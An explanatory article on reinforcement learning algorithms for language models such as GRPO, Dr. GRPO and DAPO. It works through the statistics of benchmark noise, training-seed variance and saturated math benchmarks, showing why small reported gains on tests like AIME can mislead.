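# Benchmark overfitting in reinforcement learning for language models: why small algorithmic gains on saturated benchmarks can mislead

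## How reinforcement learning for language models works and how its gains are measured

Benchmark overfitting occurs when a model, or a method for training models, does well on one particular test without being correspondingly better at that kind of problem in general. It matters in reinforcement learning for large language models because researchers keep publishing small changes to the training algorithm, usually supported by a gain of a few percentage points on competition mathematics. Some of these gains are real, but others can appear even when the new algorithm is no better than the old one. Understanding how requires knowing what the algorithm does, how little a typical change alters, and where the score comes from.

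In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the well-scored answers more likely. For chat assistants, the scorer has usually been a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to Lambert and colleagues. It became famous when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. A gain of about sixty points is too large to be due to chance,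 but a gain of three points might be.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained that model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an extra network called a critic, which predicts the model's score so that training can reward answers that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the critic and instead samples several answers to the same problem, using their average score as the prediction. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per problem and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16; the open model Olmo 3 used 8, according to Wolfe's *GRPO++*.

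Take eight, then. The model produces eight complete answers (rollouts) to one problem, and the checker finds two correct and six wrong. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The checker evaluates only the final result, and every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of the whole answer, so training reinforces a bad step in a correct solution as much as the good steps around it.

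Now the update. For every token, the training program computes a ratio ρ: the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Training pushes ρ up where the advantage is positive and down where it is negative, but only so far. The quantity it maximizes is the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

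with ε commonly set at 0.2. Once a token in a correct answer has become 20% more likely, raising it further earns nothing on this batch, and once a token in a wrong answer has become 20% less likely, the push downward stops too. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, explains the clipping as caution: a good result may have been a coincidence, so one batch should not move the model far. (The original GRPO also penalizes drift away from a reference model. Many later recipes leave that penalty out.) Then the model samples answers to new problems and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek ran it for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems in each.

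If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no learning signal. A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time produces such a group about once in ten tries. Very easy and very hard problems produce them far more often. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses 215,608 math problems with known solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal.

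### What a new algorithm changes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to two divisions in GRPO. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), leaves out the division by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

In the example, correct answers now get 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The ratio is still three to one, so within this problem only the size of the update has changed. The problem's weight relative to other problems changes too. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.33 for a group with one correct answer out of eight and 0.5 for an evenly split group, so it multiplies the first group's values by about 3 and the second's by 2. Dr. GRPO omits this division and scales both groups the same.

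GRPO also divides by length, averaging over the tokens of each answer separately. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000, which somewhat favors longer wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number instead. Liu and colleagues claimed that it wastes fewer tokens while maintaining the same reasoning performance.

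DAPO, from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, is a bigger package, with four changes. Three of them are visible in its objective:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-0.2,\,1+0.28)\,A_i\big),\quad 0<k<G$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, the index $t$ runs over its tokens, and $k$ is the number of correct answers in a group of $G$. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one update before clipping applies, compared with 0.012 under GRPO. This is meant to preserve rare alternatives, since Yu and colleagues saw plain GRPO drift towards near-identical answers. The condition $0<k<G$ discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which provide no signal, and DAPO samples replacements. The sum runs over all tokens together, which gives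 long answers more weight than they have in GRPO. DAPO also changes the reward so that an answer starts to lose credit past 16,384 tokens, up to a full point at 20,480. For the group with two correct answers out of eight, DAPO assigns the same advantages as GRPO, 1.73 and −0.58, provided no answer exceeds 16,384 tokens.

These two modifications are among the best known in the field, and each can be written in one line. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the variants as GRPO with one or two terms changed. Some algorithms with different names are even more alike. RLOO, which many papers list separately, compares each answer with the average of the other seven. This gives advantages of 0.86 and −0.29, which are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by 8/7, a constant factor that a change in the learning rate can offset.

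Zhou and colleagues sort the many such variants into algorithms that compute the update differently, algorithms that pursue a somewhat different goal, such as variety or brevity, and algorithms that save samples or computing time. Some variants build on others. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), for example, starts from DAPO and amplifies the advantages according to difficulty. Even a small change can be useful, because training applies it thousands of times and the effects can compound. Researchers have to measure whether they do, because they can't tell from the formula alone.

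### Why mathematics, and which tests

Mathematics became the standard testing ground mostly because experiments in it are inexpensive. Checking an answer takes a few lines of code, whereas a reward model is usually about as large as the model being trained. Competition archives supply thousands of problems with known answers, and researchers can adapt them to make checking easier. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer became an integer, and released the resulting 17,000 problems. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now asks for k + m + n when the answer has the form k − m√n, which makes 19. Researchers can also download capable open models to train. Liu and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters in 27 hours on eight graphics processors, and Raschka describes a project that trained a smaller one on 7,000 examples for 42 dollars.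 A small university group can therefore afford to invent an algorithm and test it.

The same few tests turn up in paper after paper. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems a year, each with an integer answer. The usual AMC set, from the competition a level below, has 40. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition questions. Minerva Math contains quantitative questions at university level, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems. The sizes deserve attention: one problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC and 0.2 on MATH-500. (MATH-500 has a different weakness, since DeepSeek-R1 already scored 97.3% on it in January 2025.)

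The choice of models is just as narrow. Researchers mostly start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Qwen2.5-Math, Meta's Llama 3.1, or the DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Qwen2.5-Math had extra pretraining on mathematics. The distillations are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by R1, with no reinforcement learning on reasoning. The base model is whichever model the reinforcement learning starts from, even if it is a distillation that has already had a good deal of training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the settings of published reasoning models, ten of them trained with reinforcement learning. All ten descend from Qwen2.5-Math. Three start from it directly, and the other seven start from a distillation that DeepSeek built on it.

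### The score

A language model picks its words partly at random, and a second attempt at the same problem may end differently. The usual score, Pass@1, is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems of the test. Researchers estimate it by sampling k answers to each problem and taking the fraction that are right:

$$\text{pass@1} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

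where $p_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many papers call this estimate avg@k. DeepSeek used k = 64 for AIME and 16 for MATH-500, and Yu and colleagues used 32 for AIME. Practice varies a lot, though. Among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tabulated, k ran from 1 to 64.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) illustrates why a single attempt is not enough. It reports repeated runs of the same model, the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, on AIME 2024. Individual runs scored from 60% to 80%, while the running average settled near 71%.

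Pass@k has a similar name but measures the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a Pass@1 of 25% on it and a Pass@8 of about 90%. Reinforcement learning depends on the model finding a correct answer within several tries, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group is wrong. Liu and colleagues compared base models by Pass@8 for this reason. The Qwen2.5 models scored highest, which Liu and colleagues think may partly explain why so many projects use them.

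Training can improve some measures of accuracy while barely changing Pass@k. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but not Pass@k, and DeepSeek concluded that the model had become more reliable at giving correct answers it could already produce. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR, a small model trained from an R1 distillation, gained 9.0 points over its base model in Pass@1 on AIME 2024 but only 0.2 points in Pass@10. Unlike some others, they did not find that reinforcement learning consistently lowers Pass@k. A gain in Pass@1 is still useful because users normally ask once, but it isn't by itself evidence that the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

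### Training gain and algorithmic gain

"Gain" can mean two things. The training gain is a model's score after reinforcement learning minus the base model's score. The algorithmic gain is the score of a model trained with the new algorithm minus the score of one trained with the baseline algorithm, where both start from the same base model and preferably use the same data and computing time.

Yu and colleagues' results show the difference between training gain and algorithmic gain. Their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored close to 0% on AIME 2024. Training it with plain GRPO raised the score to 30%, and training it with DAPO instead raised it to 50%. DAPO's training gain is therefore about 50 points, and its algorithmic gain over GRPO is 20. Reporting only the base model's score and DAPO's would make the whole gain look like the effect of the new algorithm, even though GRPO also produces 30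 points of it.

Twenty points is a large gain for an algorithmic improvement, but it combines five changes. Yu and colleagues added them one after another and gained 6, 2, 3, 1 and 8 points. Most papers propose something comparable to one of these changes. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached 47%, which DAPO beat by 3 points, though with half the training steps.

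The contrast is starker on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues rescored three published models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model scored 64.3%, and the three trained models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. Training therefore added about 12 to 15 points, while the best and worst trained models differed by only 2.9 points, some of which may come from differences in training data. The gains over the base model are evidence that reinforcement learning works, but they are almost no evidence that one team's method is better than another's.

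### Three things that "overfitting" can mean

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. Yu and colleagues saw signs of this in their training runs, where the final reward on training problems had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems. In arguments about benchmark gains, "overfitting" usually refers to one of three other things, which call for different checks.

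A method can be overfit to the chance variation in a test even when nothing is wrong with the model itself. If a team tries ten settings, scores each on the same thirty problems and publishes the best, part of that setting's lead is luck. The lead shrinks when someone repeats the training or uses a different test.

A model can also overfit a benchmark if its training data included the test questions or their answers. Its high score is then repeatable, so rerunning the evaluation won't reveal the overfitting. Detecting it requires problems written after the training data was collected.

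Training can also fit a narrow kind of task. A model may get better at competition problems with short numerical answers, including new ones, but no better at programming or writing proofs. To detect this, evaluators have to test the model on other kinds of tasks, not just on new competition problems.

Published results do not always show which of these has happened. LIMR, one of the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base model. On AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, compared with the base model's 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this pattern overfitting, but the term does not identify the cause. A narrow skill is a poor explanation because both tests come from the same competition. Luck in sampling the answers is also a poor explanation because each score is an average over ten runs. The developers may have chosen their settings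 using the 2024 problems, or the base model may have seen those problems in pretraining. Either could produce scores like these, and the four scores are not enough to determine which happened.

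## Random variation in test scores and between training runs

Suppose a new algorithm scores 33% on AIME 2024 and the baseline scores 30%. The difference is one problem out of thirty, and luck could produce it in three ways. The test may contain problems that happen to suit the new algorithm. The model may have sampled unusually good answers. Or the training run may have gone unusually well, in which case the resulting model really is better than the baseline's, but a second run of the same algorithm might not produce a better model. Sampling more answers to each problem is the easiest remedy, but it only reduces the luck in sampling.

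### The variance of a score difference

Take two algorithms and train S models with each, changing only the training seed. Every model answers the same n problems, k times each. Let D̂ be the difference between the two average scores. If the runs are independent and the two algorithms are about equally noisy, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D)\approx\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{2v}{nkS}+\frac{2\tau^2}{S}$$

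The term with ω comes from the choice of problems. ω is the standard deviation, across problems, of the true difference between the algorithms. If one algorithm is three points better on every problem, ω is zero and it doesn't matter which thirty problems the test contains. If it is much better at geometry and worse at counting, the result depends on how much geometry the test contains.

The term with v comes from sampling answers. The model has some chance p of answering each problem correctly, and v is the average of p(1 − p) over the problems. A problem that the model always solves adds nothing to v, and one that it solves half the time adds the most.

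The term with τ comes from training. τ is the standard deviation, across training runs, of the accuracy a model would have on this test if we sampled unlimited answers to each question.

Raising k therefore shrinks only the sampling term. A longer test shrinks the problem term and the sampling term. More training runs shrink the sampling term and the training term. (A longer test also tends to lower τ a little, because whether a run happened to learn one particular trick matters less among 500 problems than among 30.)

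In a made-up but plausible example, n = 30, k = 10, S = 1, ω = 0.15, v = 0.069 and τ = 0.02. The standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the variance, is then 4.5 points. Raising k from 10 to 64 reduces it only to 4.0, because most of the variance comes from sources other than sampling. Keeping k at 10 but using five training runs per algorithm (S = 5) reduces it to 3.2.

The problem term ω belongs in the sum if the claim is about competition mathematics in general, but not if the claim is only that one algorithm beats another on the thirty problems of AIME 2024, because those problems are fixed. Papers usually measure performance on a fixed set of problems and hope the result holds more broadly.

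*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) breaks down the variance of an evaluation in the same way, but without the training term. The two parts are data variance, from the questions, and prediction variance, from the sampled answers, and the paper points out that averaging over answers reduces only the prediction variance. Both parts can be large, as they are for a model from the previous section, R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distillations. It averages 28.7% on AIME 2024. At that accuracy, the score from one pass through thirty randomly drawn problems has a standard deviation of √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Repeated passes through the same thirty problems give a standard deviation of only 4.8 points. The rest, √(8.3² − 4.8²) or about 6.7 points, comes from which problems are drawn.

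Much of that 6.7 cancels when two models are compared on the same test, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. Only differences in what the models find hard remain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* checked this on hundreds of thousands of pairs of models and found that sampling noise is typically larger than question noise once the comparison is paired by question. Extra answers to each question are therefore often worth generating after all, at least when comparing two finished models.

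The same work gives a rule of thumb that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference between two models' scores is about as large as the simple variance of one model's score, p(1 − p)/n, where p is accuracy and n is the number of problems. With one answer per problem, the standard error of the difference is then about 8.4 points at 30% accuracy on AIME, which has 30 problems, and 1.6 points at 85% on MATH-500, which has 500.

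### Twenty evaluations of the same model

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured sampling noise by running nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, twenty times each on AIME 2024, the 40-problem AMC set and MATH-500, changing only the evaluation seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and up to 13 on AMC.

The paper describes this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper end cannot be right. Even if every problem were a coin flip, the average of thirty independent answers would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the paper's table of results over ten seeds, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 go no higher than 8.9, and most lie between 3 and 7. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst of twenty runs, since twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 typically span about 15. A 20-point lead in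 a single run would mean little if the true standard deviation were 15, but it is fairly good evidence if the standard deviation is 4.8.

Averaging scores over repeated passes reduces this kind of noise, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten passes for small tests. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of passes, with no threshold at ten. For R1-Distill-1.5B, it goes from 4.8 points at one pass to 3.4 at two, 1.5 at ten and 0.6 at sixty-four. Ten is a reasonable compromise between precision and compute.

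Now compare two models that each have a ten-pass average and a standard deviation like R1-Distill's. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2}{10}+\frac{4.8^2}{10}}\approx 2.1\ \text{points}$$

A difference must be at least about 4.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and many of the gains that papers report on AIME are smaller. With 64 passes, the threshold falls to about 1.7 points, which is low enough to be useful, but only for testing whether one finished model beats another on those thirty problems.

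### Settings, hardware and software

Averaging over more samples doesn't remove variation caused by different sampling settings. Temperature controls how closely a model sticks to its most probable next word. At 0 it always takes the top choice, and at 1 it samples words in proportion to their probabilities. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most probable words, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the same model's average score changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. If a team scores its baseline at temperature 0 and its new model at 0.6, taking more samples won't make the comparison fair.

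At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer to a problem every time, so the random variation in its score comes from training rather than sampling. The LIMO and Oat-Zero developers evaluated their models at this setting, with a single answer per problem. A slightly different training run would have produced a model that solved a few different problems. Repeating the evaluation can't reveal this variation, because it retests the same trained model.

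Hardware can also change the score. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny change in a probability can change which word the model picks, which then alters the rest of the solution. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and saw differences on AIME 2024 of up to 8 points for an OpenRS model (one of a family of small reasoning models) and up to 6 for the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation. They attribute these differences to the hardware, but part of the spread is probably sampling noise. Given how much these models' scores vary from pass to pass, five ten-pass averages would usually span 3 to 6 points even on identical machines. The experiment still supports running both sides of a comparison on the same machines, but it is weak evidence of how large the hardware effect is.

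The evidence that evaluation software affects scores is even weaker. The same study scored two models with two popular evaluation programs, using three seeds each. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Because the standard deviation is about 3 points per pass, a 4.5-point gap between three-pass averages is only suggestive.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, that gave averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%. Random variation in which questions were drawn would rarely produce a gap that large, so something else about the two evaluations probably differed. Verma had not found the cause and declined to quote either number as the agent's score.

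### Which gains survived re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same hardware and software to rescore nine models that other teams had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. They tuned the sampling settings separately for each model and ran ten passes on the AIME and AMC tests and three on the larger tests. The table gives their AIME 2024 averages with the standard deviation over ten passes. The calculation above gives the standard errors of the gains from these standard deviations.

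| Model | AIME 2024 score | Gain over R1-Distill | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | – |
| L1-Exact | 24.4 ± 3.3 | −4.3 | 1.8 |
| L1-Max | 27.7 ± 4.2 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | +0.2 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | +2.6 | 2.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | +3.3 | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | +6.0 | 2.3 |
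| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | +7.6 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | +8.3 | 2.6 |

The OpenRS models were the clearest disappointment. Their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement. The two L1 models did not improve either, which is unsurprising because they were trained to give shorter answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also count STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, although its gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. In a single comparison, a result that extreme would occur by chance a little under 2% of the time. But nine models on six tests make 54 comparisons, so about one should look this good by chance. STILL-3 made only small gains on four of the other five tests and lost half a point on the fifth, so their conclusion is sensible.

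DeepScaleR is the model whose improvement the study calls robust. It gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024, more than three standard errors, and between 2.9 and 8.0 points on four of the other five tests. The study's opening figure seems to contradict this. According to its caption, all the recent improvements fall within the range of R1-Distill's own scores, so the methods do not significantly outperform it. The finding on DeepScaleR in the body of the paper is more reliable, because the figure compares averages with the spread of single passes. A single pass of R1-Distill can easily reach 37%, but an average of ten passes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, almost never would.

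FastCuRL and DeepScaleR both beat the model they started from, but their scores do not show which training method is better. Hochlehnert and colleagues rank FastCuRL lower, mainly because its gain on AIME 2025 was smaller. In the same table, however, FastCuRL is slightly ahead on AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and the 0.7-point gap between the two models on AIME 2024 is about a quarter of its standard error.

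Every model in the table comes from a single training run. The ten passes measure how much DeepScaleR's answers vary, but not how much the model would differ if it were trained again the same way with another seed.

### Variation between training runs

Repeating a training run takes far more computing time than repeating an evaluation. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* that training R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model by current standards, took four to five days on eight high-end graphics processors. Their main tables use one run per configuration, which they describe as common practice.

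The training seed usually fixes the order of the problems and the random draws behind each rollout. Suppose the model happens to sample a correct answer to a hard problem in the first hundred steps of one run but not of another. GRPO reinforces that answer in the first run only. The two models then generate different rollouts and receive different updates for thousands of steps.

Researchers were already concerned about random variation in earlier work on reinforcement learning for simulated robots and video games. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite two papers from that period, Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They cite the second for the observation that these algorithms are sensitive to changes as minor as the random seed. Some researchers have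 argued that reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning is computationally infeasible.

How many runs would be enough? Let s be the standard deviation of the final score between training runs of the same method. The difference between two averages of S runs each has a standard error of s√(2/S). To have a good chance of detecting a true difference D, that difference must be $z_a + z_b$ standard errors, where $z_a$ = 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and $z_b$ = 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Solving for S gives the number of runs per method:

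$$S=\frac{2(z_a+z_b)^2s^2}{D^2}$$

Verma estimates s at about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the runs. If each run takes a day on eight processors, a proper test of a 2-point gain would take more than six months on those processors. Verma concludes that most small gains in the literature would not meet this standard, and neither would most of the gains in the book from before its author did this calculation.

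The conclusion depends entirely on s, so it matters what s measures. Verma warns against substituting the wobble between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a small test, because neither describes how independent runs differ. But the measured s does contain sampling noise. In the notation of the variance formula, the spread between runs on a given test is

$$s^2=\tau^2+\frac{v}{nk}$$

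R1-Distill's score on a single pass through AIME has a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, even without retraining. If someone measured s from single passes, most of it could be sampling noise, and sampling more answers per problem would remove that noise with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for 99 training runs. Verma makes a similar point about reducing s, using an example from training. A model stored in a 4-bit number format varied about a third as much between seeds as one in the usual 16-bit format, which reduced the number of runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7.

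Other measurements of s range from a few tenths of a point to almost 7 points.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports large variation between random seeds, though in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written solutions, rather than in reinforcement learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek, running one configuration with three different seeds. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Every effect of data or training recipe that they had measured in single runs was smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. Two of the three scores are nearly identical, however, so the variation looks more like an occasional failure than steady noise. The low run failed to write its final answer in the requested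 form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its score on logic problems collapsed.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI coding agents tried to improve small language models, also reports standard deviations over three training seeds. Most were between 1 and 3 points, but one agent's models had a standard deviation of 5.6 points in mathematics and another's had 6.9 in programming. The 5.6 fell to 1.7 when the evaluation used the checkpoint with the best proxy score from each run instead of the last one. Some of this spread may come from the agents' decisions as well as the randomness of training.

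The reported differences between runs are smaller for reinforcement learning itself. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one configuration twice. The two runs differed by at most 2.1 points on every test except GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they differed by 4.0.

*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller spread for a 9-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. Three runs with DAPO scored 84.64%, 84.18% and 84.79%, a standard deviation of 0.32 points, and three runs with the paper's own method had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. Each score is an average over fourteen benchmarks with eight answers per question, which leaves very little sampling noise and limits the effect of a lucky result on any one benchmark.

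Jia and colleagues found that repeated training runs scored similarly even on single tests. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with each of eight methods and sampled 256 answers per problem. Their confidence intervals imply standard deviations between runs of about 0.1 to 0.7 points, and of 0.2 to 0.3 points on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated a model that another team had trained from the same base, and its score had a standard deviation of 3.2 points from pass to pass. Averaging over 256 answers would reduce that to 0.2, so the three training runs differed hardly more than three evaluations of one model would.

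If s is 0.3 points, the power formula gives a requirement of less than one run to detect a 2-point gain. The formula isn't reliable for so few runs, but two or three would clearly be enough. Whether a 2-point gain needs three runs or ninety-nine therefore depends on the model, the method and the test, so a team has to measure s by repeating its own baseline rather than rely on a value from another paper.

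### What three runs per method can show

Three runs give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Larger samples are rare, although the DataFlex-RL study used twelve seeds.

Three runs can nevertheless be enough to establish a difference if the gain is large compared with the spread. Xiao and colleagues ran DAPO and their own method with the same three seeds, 42, 43 and 44, from the same starting model, with the same data and the same number of updates. The gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. A paired test treats these as three measurements of one quantity. Their mean is 3.15 and their standard deviation 0.61, so

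$$t=\frac{3.15}{0.61/\sqrt{3}}\approx 9.0$$

With only three pairs, t must exceed 4.30 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for large samples. It easily exceeds that threshold (p = 0.012), so training luck is an unlikely explanation for the measured algorithmic gain over DAPO. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points, which leaves its size uncertain by a factor of almost three.

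By the same arithmetic, three runs are too few when the gains vary widely. The average gain has to be at least 4.30/√3, or about 2.5, times the standard deviation of the paired gains. For Xiao and colleagues that was 1.5 points. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 5 points between independent runs, the gains would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and only an average gain of more than 17 points would pass.

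Pairing runs by seed is supposed to lower this threshold. If a seed puts the problems in an order that helps both methods, subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared luck. Pairing didn't help in this experiment. DAPO's best seed was the other method's worst, and the gains varied slightly more than they would have if the runs had been unrelated. That is unsurprising with so few runs, and it may also be typical, because two methods that start from the same seed soon produce different rollouts and no longer share much luck. Matching seeds takes no extra compute, but it can't be relied on to make up for having few runs.

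The t-test also assumes that run-to-run differences roughly follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with three numbers. Without that assumption, three wins out of three are weak evidence, since one of two equally good methods would win all three a quarter of the time. If one run in three goes badly wrong, as in the Greek experiment, a team that trains three models still has a 30% chance of seeing no failures and, in good faith, reporting a small standard deviation.

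Even a difference that holds up across training seeds may not extend beyond the test. Jia and colleagues propose a method called GAPO, which allows larger updates for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. Their strongest baseline was GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token's. Over three seeds, GAPO scored 1.72 points higher on AIME 2024, with a p-value below 0.001. On AMC it scored 1.86 points lower, with a p-value below 0.01. (They describe the differences as paired, but used Welch's test, which treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. Given how little pairing helped in the previous example, this probably matters little.)

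Both differences may well be repeatable. The gain of 1.72 points on AIME amounts to about half a problem per pass, and the loss of 1.86 points on AMC to about three quarters of a problem. Jia and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, since their method favors rare correct answers, which come from hard problems. They may be right, but it is equally possible that GAPO happens to do better on a few of the thirty AIME problems and worse on a few of the forty AMC problems. Testing on another set of hard problems would distinguish these explanations, but more training seeds would not, because every seed would be tested on the same problems.

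## What happens to comparisons when a benchmark is nearly solved

Even careful testing can't separate two methods on some benchmarks, because both methods already solve almost every problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the scores are that close but well below the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models' scores may spread out again. Other work uses a simpler threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, counts a benchmark as saturated once the best models score above 90%.

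### Solved for some models, hard for others

According to its page *AIME* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Its last table, from April 2026, covers the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, with eight attempts at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 98.1%, and the top thirteen models all score above 94%, but scores across all 96 models go as low as 0.4%. The newest edition of the competition is no harder for the best models, with a top result of 99.2% in LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, a tracker of published scores.

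On MATH-500, the five best scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected run from 98.2% to 99.2%, high enough to show that the benchmark is saturated. Those scores belong to models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and newer figures are scarce. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MATH-500 score. It adds that a developer may leave out a benchmark for reasons of cost or strategy, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation.

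MathArena, an evaluation platform run mainly from ETH Zurich, has retired its competition benchmarks and now takes questions from recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that even on such questions, the best model's score rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% in a year.

Most experiments with new training algorithms use far weaker models. R1-Distill-1.5B averages 28.7% on AIME 2024. The baseline in *MADA-RL* (2026) scores 69.9% on MATH-500 and 19.6% on AIME 2025. The paper labels this baseline DeepSeek-R1, but with scores this low it is evidently one of the small distillations. For these models, neither AIME nor MATH-500 is close to saturated.

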